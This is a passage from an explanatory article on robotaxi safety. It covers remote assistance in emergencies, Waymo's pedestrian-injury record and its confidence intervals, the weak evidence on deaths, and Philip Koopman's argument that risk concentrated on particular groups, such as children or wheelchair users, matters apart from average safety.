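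The third condition rules out remote help in most emergencies. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, while the Santa Monica car had about a second between detecting the girl and hitting her. Remote assistants are more useful when a car can safely wait, such as at a closed road or behind a stopped school bus.

Many cars may also need help at once. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that groups of Waymo cars stood motionless at intersections during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. Koopman wants companies to plan for enough assistants to handle such surges.

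### What the injury record shows

Crash statistics measure how well perception, driving decisions and safeguards work together. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, 92% fewer than the estimated 93 for human drivers. If that estimate were exact, chance variation in a count of seven would give a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 97% for the reduction. The real uncertainty is larger because the figure for human drivers is also uncertain.

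The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently estimated a 68% reduction in all police-reportable crashes, including minor ones. This supports the direction of Waymo's result but does not confirm the 92% figure. Koopman adds in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a fair comparison has to account for the safety equipment that a new robotaxi has and many old cars lack.

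On a favorable reading of its record, Waymo can show that its cars handle rare events well enough without knowing what all of those events are. The 271.3 million miles included rare events roughly as often as they occur on those streets, whether or not anyone had thought of them. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the cars would injure a pedestrian about once every 19 million miles, compared with once every 2.9 million for human drivers. If the cars often injured people because they failed in unfamiliar situations, the total should already be higher. This is strong evidence about ordinary injuries, as long as the software and the cities stay similar.

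The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Koopman puts US road deaths at about 40,000 a year, fewer than 10,000 of them pedestrians, so the expected number of pedestrian deaths is below 0.75. A fleet as deadly to pedestrians as human drivers would therefore have about an even chance of killing no pedestrians over that distance.

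### Concentrated risk

Even a reliable reduction in deaths would not determine who still dies. Koopman imagines that self-driving cars replace all human drivers tomorrow and US road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He stresses that he does not expect this to happen, but argues that the public would not accept it even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year.

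The example combines two objections, since the cars both concentrate the harm on children and drive recklessly. Another of his examples raises only the objection about concentrated harm. Robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall significantly, yet people who can't afford the rides are in more danger than before.

Koopman therefore rejects any single score for safety. He wants a fleet to meet several separate requirements, including a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and obedience to traffic laws except where a reasonable driver would break them. A fleet that failed any one of them would be unacceptable, even if it was safe on average.

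A strict version of this rule would ban the cars in his first example, which would save the 10,000 children but leave 40,000 other people to die each year, some of them also children. His argument is more convincing as a prediction of public reaction and as a reason to fix such a pattern quickly. A fault that always occurs in school crosswalks should be easier to find than one whose victims have nothing in common.

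Waymo's crash totals limit how much harm its cars could have done to any large group. Even if all seven injury crashes had involved children, the fleet would have injured more children than human drivers only if children made up less than about 8% of the 93 expected cases. Allowing for chance variation raises that threshold to about 16%. Smaller groups, such as road workers or wheelchair users, could still face a higher risk.

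For those groups, a company would need evidence from encounters in which nobody gets hurt. It could compare the distance at which its cars first detect wheelchair users with the distance for people on foot in similar light and traffic. A consistently shorter distance for wheelchair users would reveal the higher risk before injury statistics could.
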